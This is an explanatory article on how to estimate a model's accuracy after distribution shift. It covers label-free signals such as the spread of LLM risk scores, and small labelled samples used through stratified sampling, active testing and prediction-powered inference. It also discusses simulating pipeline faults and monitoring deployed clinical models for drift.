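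The spread is informative because language models often fail by giving nearly the same answer for every row. A model that gives every patient a risk of 5% looks very confident because its answers are all close to 0, but their standard deviation is zero and it can't tell one patient from another. The nuclear norm detects a similar failure in image classifiers, where too many predictions fall into too few classes. If the model gives half of the patients a risk of 10% and the other half 90%, the standard deviation is 0.4. GPT-4o mini's average AUROC was 0.84 on the tasks where its risk scores had a standard deviation of at least 0.4, compared with 0.72 over all tasks.

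A model's predictions can be widely spread without sorting the patients correctly. If it assigned the 10% and 90% at random, it would have the same standard deviation but an AUROC of 0.5, and Ren and colleagues did find large outliers. The signal also depends on how common the outcome is. If 5% of patients have a disease, a perfect model that gives 100% to the sick and 0% to everybody else has a standard deviation of only 0.22, so a threshold of 0.4 would exclude it. The method may look more reliable on the study's extra tasks than it would with rarer outcomes, because the researchers split every numerical column at its median, which makes the two outcomes about equally common.

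The shape of the risk score distribution helps slightly in predicting AUROC. Ren and colleagues trained a regression to predict AUROC from 201 percentiles of the risk scores and tested it on unseen datasets. For Llama, its forecasts were somewhat more accurate than those based on the standard deviation. Risk scores clustered near 0 and 1 predicted a higher AUROC for GPT-4o mini, whereas a broad range of scores did so for Llama, so a rule learned from one model may not suit another.

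The risk scores can't be used directly as probabilities. The median ECE was 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.17 for Llama, and on many tasks a model's scores were almost all too high or almost all too low. This doesn't affect AUROC, which depends only on how the scores rank the rows. But a hospital that treats everyone with a risk above 20% also needs the scores themselves to be accurate, and it can't check that from their spread.

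## What a small labelled sample adds

Whether a forecast with an error of 5 points is good enough depends partly on how many labels it would take to do as well. Someone who labels n randomly chosen new inputs can use the share that the model gets right as an estimate of its accuracy p. On average, this estimate misses by about

√(2p(1 − p) / (πn))

If a model's accuracy is p, the share it gets right in a random sample of n labelled examples has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). If the sampling error is normally distributed, its mean absolute error (MAE) is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard errors. Setting this equal to the MAE of a label-free forecast and solving for n gives the number of labels that would estimate accuracy equally well. At an accuracy of 80%, a forecast with an MAE of 5 points matches a sample of about 41 labels, and one with an MAE of 10 points matches about 10. ATC's errors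 in the tests by Garg and colleagues ranged from 0.8 to 18.3 points, which at that accuracy correspond to about 1,600 labels and 3 labels respectively.

The number of labels needed to match a prediction's error depends on the accuracy itself. Matching an error of 5 points takes 64 labels if accuracy is 50%, but only 12 if it is 95%. The formula assumes that estimates from labelled samples follow a normal distribution, which is a poor fit for small samples when accuracy is near 100%. For 10 labels at 80% accuracy, it gives an error of 10.1 points, close to the exact 9.7, but at 99% it gives 2.5 points when the exact figure is 1.8. The formula also assumes that the labels are correct.

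A labelled sample is more useful than a forecast with the same MAE, though, because the sample's error is random. Statistical theory gives the expected size of that error under any kind of shift, and labelling four times as many examples halves it. A forecast's MAE is an average over past datasets, and its error on the next dataset may be mostly bias, which more unlabelled data don't reduce.

Benchmark labels have a similar limit. In the random-shift model described by Zhang and Rothenhäusler, an average over n_bench benchmark labels estimates the average on the new data with a variance proportional to 1/n_bench + δ², where δ is the strength of the shift. An average over n_new labels from the new data has a variance proportional to 1/n_new. If δ is 0.1, 10,000 benchmark labels give the same variance as about 99 new labels, and a million give the same variance as about 100.

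### Labelling the doubtful images first

In the photograph example, the forecaster knows that 60% of the new images are blurred, but not whether the model gets 70% of those right, as on the benchmark, or 50%, as under the new labelling rule. Labelling about 65 blurred images is enough to decide. If the forecaster chooses 70% when the model gets at least 40 of them right, and 50% otherwise, the choice will be wrong about one time in 20, whichever accuracy is correct. Deciding between overall accuracies of 80% and 68% from a random sample of all the new images would take about 140 labels, because the two possibilities differ by only 12 points overall, compared with 20 points on the blurred images.

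This shortcut assumes that the model still gets 95% of the sharp images right. Stratified sampling avoids this assumption by labelling some images from each group and weighting the two measured accuracies by the groups' known shares. The standard rule allocates labels to each group in proportion to its share times the standard deviation of correctness within it. If the model gets 70% of the blurred images right, they receive 76 of 100 labels, and the estimate is as precise as one from 122 random labels. Labelling 100 blurred images and assuming 95% accuracy on the sharp ones would be as precise as 212 random labels, so most of the saving in labels comes from the assumption.

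Active testing extends this idea to data without obvious groups. It chooses inputs one at a time, favouring those the model is likely to get wrong. *Active Testing* (2021) warns that uncertain inputs tend to be harder than average, so averaging the loss over them without a correction overestimates the model's loss. For example, a model with 80% accuracy on a full set of photographs might average only 72.5% on labelled samples of 100 in which 90 are blurred.

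*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual correction, the levelled unbiased risk estimator (LURE), which gives less weight to inputs that were more likely to be chosen. When the pool of N inputs is large and few are labelled, each labelled input's weight is close to 1/(Nq), where q is its chance of being chosen. Here the 10 sharp photographs have a weight of 4 each, and the 90 blurred ones have a weight of ⅔ each. The weighted number of right answers is 9.5 × 4 + 63 × ⅔ = 80, out of a total weight of 100.

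### Correcting a forecast with labels

A forecaster can also keep the label-free forecast and use the labels to measure its bias. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general method for this. Applied to accuracy, it is

estimate = (1/N) Σ g(x̃ᵢ) − (1/n) Σ (g(xⱼ) − cⱼ)

Here g(x) is a forecast of whether the model is right on input x, such as the model's confidence, and c is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first average is over N unlabelled new inputs. The second, called the rectifier, is over n labelled ones and measures how much the forecast overestimates accuracy.

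Average confidence on the new photographs is 86.4%. Suppose a random sample of 100 happens to contain 65 blurred images instead of 60, so its average confidence is 85.6%, and the model gets 79 right. The rectifier is 85.6 − 79 = 6.6 points, and the estimate is 86.4 − 6.6 = 79.8%. The labels alone would give a lower estimate, 79%, because the sample has slightly too many hard images.

The estimate is unbiased however bad g is, and this requires no assumption about the shift. The labelled and unlabelled inputs are random samples of the same data, so g has the same expected average in both and cancels out, leaving the expected value of c, which is the true accuracy. Under the new labelling rule, the model would get about 68 of the 100 images right, and the rectifier would grow to about 18 points.

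The labels have to come from the new data. If the second average is over benchmark images instead, the formula becomes DoC, and g no longer cancels because its two averages are over different distributions.

How many labels this saves depends on how well g separates right answers from wrong ones. The 95% interval is

estimate ± 1.96 √(Var(g − c)/n + Var(g)/N)

and with many unlabelled inputs only the first term matters. If g is the average confidence for each type of photograph, Var(g − c) is 0.147, compared with 0.16 for c alone, so 100 labels do the work of about 109. This is a small gain, because knowing that an image is blurred says little about whether the model got that particular image wrong.

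A forecaster can also multiply g by a constant λ in both averages. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, and that a suitable λ makes its variance no larger than that of an estimate from the labels alone. According to *No Free Lunch* (2025), the best λ is higher when the predictions follow the labels closely and lower when the predictions vary a lot. With the best λ and plenty of unlabelled data, the variance is 1 − ρ² times that from the labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between g and c. At a correlation of 0.5, 100 labels therefore give as precise an estimate as 133 labels would alone, and at 0.71 they match about 200.

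*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) combines this correction with active testing. A second model predicts labels for the whole pool, and people label the inputs where these predictions are most likely to give a wrong estimate of the tested model's loss. An input that the tested model probably gets wrong is no longer a priority if the predicted label already shows the mistake. In tests on tabular and image data, the method estimated the loss better than earlier methods, and its intervals reached the intended coverage with far fewer labels. However, a weak second model can increase the variance of the estimate. If true and predicted losses vary by similar amounts, λ = 1 reduces the variance only when the two estimates have a correlation above 0.5, and the more cautious λ = ½ only when it is above 0.25.

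Forecasters with several classifiers for one task can also pool the classifiers' scores. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) found that this was much more accurate than using the labels alone, but tested it only where the labelled and unlabelled data came from the same distribution.

### A new population or a broken pipeline

Sometimes the labels exist only for old data, but engineers know what has gone wrong with the new. In the music-service example, neither importance weighting nor transport worked when the users and the recording of their activity changed together. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, from October 2026, proposes to reproduce both changes on the labelled old records:

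1. Use the pipeline's logs to find what has changed in the recording. For example, age might be missing from 60% of the new records.
2. Damage the old records in the same way, by deleting the age from 60% of them at random and filling the gaps as the pipeline does.
3. Reweight the old records to match the new ones on features that the fault has not touched, such as country and listening activity.
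4. Run the model on the damaged records and calculate its weighted accuracy.

Step 3, importance weighting on chosen variables, assumes that people with the same values of those variables are otherwise alike in the old and new data. If the activity records are broken, the weights can't capture a change in activity among users of the same age and country.

The table gives the mean absolute errors, in points of accuracy, when the fault was missing values. The study used twelve datasets from TableShift, a collection of tabular datasets with known population shifts.

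| Method | TableShift | Music subscriptions | Loan defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of no change | 3.38 | 13.45 | 6.71 |
| Importance weighting on all features | 2.55 | 4.87 | 1.80 |
| Transport | 5.79 | 6.27 | 1.61 |
| Reproducing the population change only | 2.54 | 4.50 | 3.00 |
| Reproducing the recording change only | 2.69 | 12.32 | 5.60 |
| Reproducing both | 1.70 | 2.95 | 1.46 |

On TableShift, the forecast's error fell from 3.38 to 1.70 points. At 80% accuracy, this makes the forecast about as accurate as an estimate from 350 labels, up from about 90. For the F1 score on loan defaults, however, forecasting no change was slightly better than reproducing both changes.

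The conditions favoured the method, because the researchers added simulated faults to real datasets and, in the main tests, supplied it with the exact fault that had occurred. When they introduced four faults at once and disclosed only some, the errors grew with the number left out. They also followed a subscription model through twelve simulated weeks of use. The forecast missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of users who cancelled nearly doubled from the week before. None of the added faults had caused this fall, and the labels that would reveal it take 37 days to arrive.

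### Monitoring models in use

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) provides some evidence on how label-free signals compare with labels that arrive later. It followed four AI systems through 18 to 24 months of routine use in one large healthcare organisation, during which nobody retrained the models or changed their thresholds. The table compares the systems' results before deployment with those from the seventh month onward. The calibration slope is 1 when differences in predicted risk match differences in actual risk, and below 1 when the predictions are too extreme.

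| System | Wait for labels | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration of ward patients | 1–3 days | 0.82 → 0.78 | 1.01 → 0.71 |
| Sepsis risk | 3–14 days | 0.80 → 0.75 | 0.99 → 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 2–8 weeks | 0.84 → 0.82 | 1.02 → 0.85 |
| Risk of bad outcomes from scans | 7–30 days | 0.86 → 0.79 | 1.03 → 0.89 |

Two label-free signals, the share of missing inputs and the delay before data reached the model, worsened before calibration did or at the same time. More missing inputs went with a lower calibration slope in all four systems, while changes in patient demographics had almost no association with it, so monitoring demographics alone would have missed most of this deterioration. But these are associations in four anonymised systems, and Kopanitsa did not convert the signals into forecasts of performance. The signals are a good reason to start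 labelling, but they can't be used to estimate how much a model's performance has fallen.

Alarms based on the data can also go off wrongly or fail to go off. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) used past records from seven Toronto hospitals to simulate deploying a model that predicts deaths. The detector found changes in how often one hospital ordered certain blood tests, and the model did get worse for some groups. Its AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. But the detector found no shift for the COVID-19 period as a whole, although a 14-day window revealed one in April 2020.

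In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) show the opposite failure. They altered the internal features of two chest X-ray classifiers only in directions that the final layer ignores, so the predictions stayed the same. A monitor of those features raised an alarm in all six trials, while a monitor of the logits raised none. Under 30 artificial changes to the images, the feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the logit monitor in 52%.

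A random labelled sample avoids the question of what an alarm means. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked a system that had screened more than 600,000 patients for eye disease caused by diabetes. They took 4,537 patients at random, fewer than 1%, and found that the system detected 97.0% of severe cases and correctly cleared 96.4% of the other patients. A rate of about 96% measured on that many people has a margin of error of about 0.6 points, and the margin would be the same with six million patients. (The figure for severe cases is less certain, because it rests on only the patients who had severe disease.)

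### When labels come too late

Some labels arrive too late for the decision. A bank may wait months to learn whether a borrower defaults, and the first labels to arrive are not a random sample, since a loan from last month has an outcome only if the borrower repaid or defaulted early. Hospital laboratory results are not a random sample either, because they exist only for patients whose doctors ordered the test. *Beyond the Training Distribution* estimated the error of a model trained at one hospital's intensive care unit when applied at three others. It found that correcting for only the new mix of patients or only the missing results can misrepresent performance. Prediction-powered inference doesn't correct for this selection by itself, because its rectifier is unbiased only if the labelled cases are a random sample.

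Checking accuracy on a rare group can take many labels, even when each label is quick. If 1% of the new photographs were blurred, a random sample would have to contain 6,500 images to include 65 blurred ones. A forecaster can pick out blurred images without labels, but finding cases of a rare disease requires diagnosing them. Han and colleagues calculate how many labelled examples are needed when a model gives a list of plausible labels for each case and the list must include the true label for 90% of every class. With ten classes and 95% confidence that all ten meet the target, their method needs at least 57 labelled examples of each class before it can leave that class off any list. For a class that makes up 1% of the data, finding 57 examples takes about 5,700 random labels.

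Data that do not exist yet can only be simulated. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) alters chest X-rays to imitate a different scanner or a different group of patients and measures how the classifier's performance changes. Across many models and shifts, the simulated changes in performance correlated at 0.93 with the real ones, compared with 0.30 for the best older method. Kendall's τ was only 0.49, meaning that the simulation put about three-quarters of pairs in the right order. The effects of a change in patients were harder to predict than those of a change in scanner, because they were smaller and more variable. The method also requires someone to guess which change will occur.
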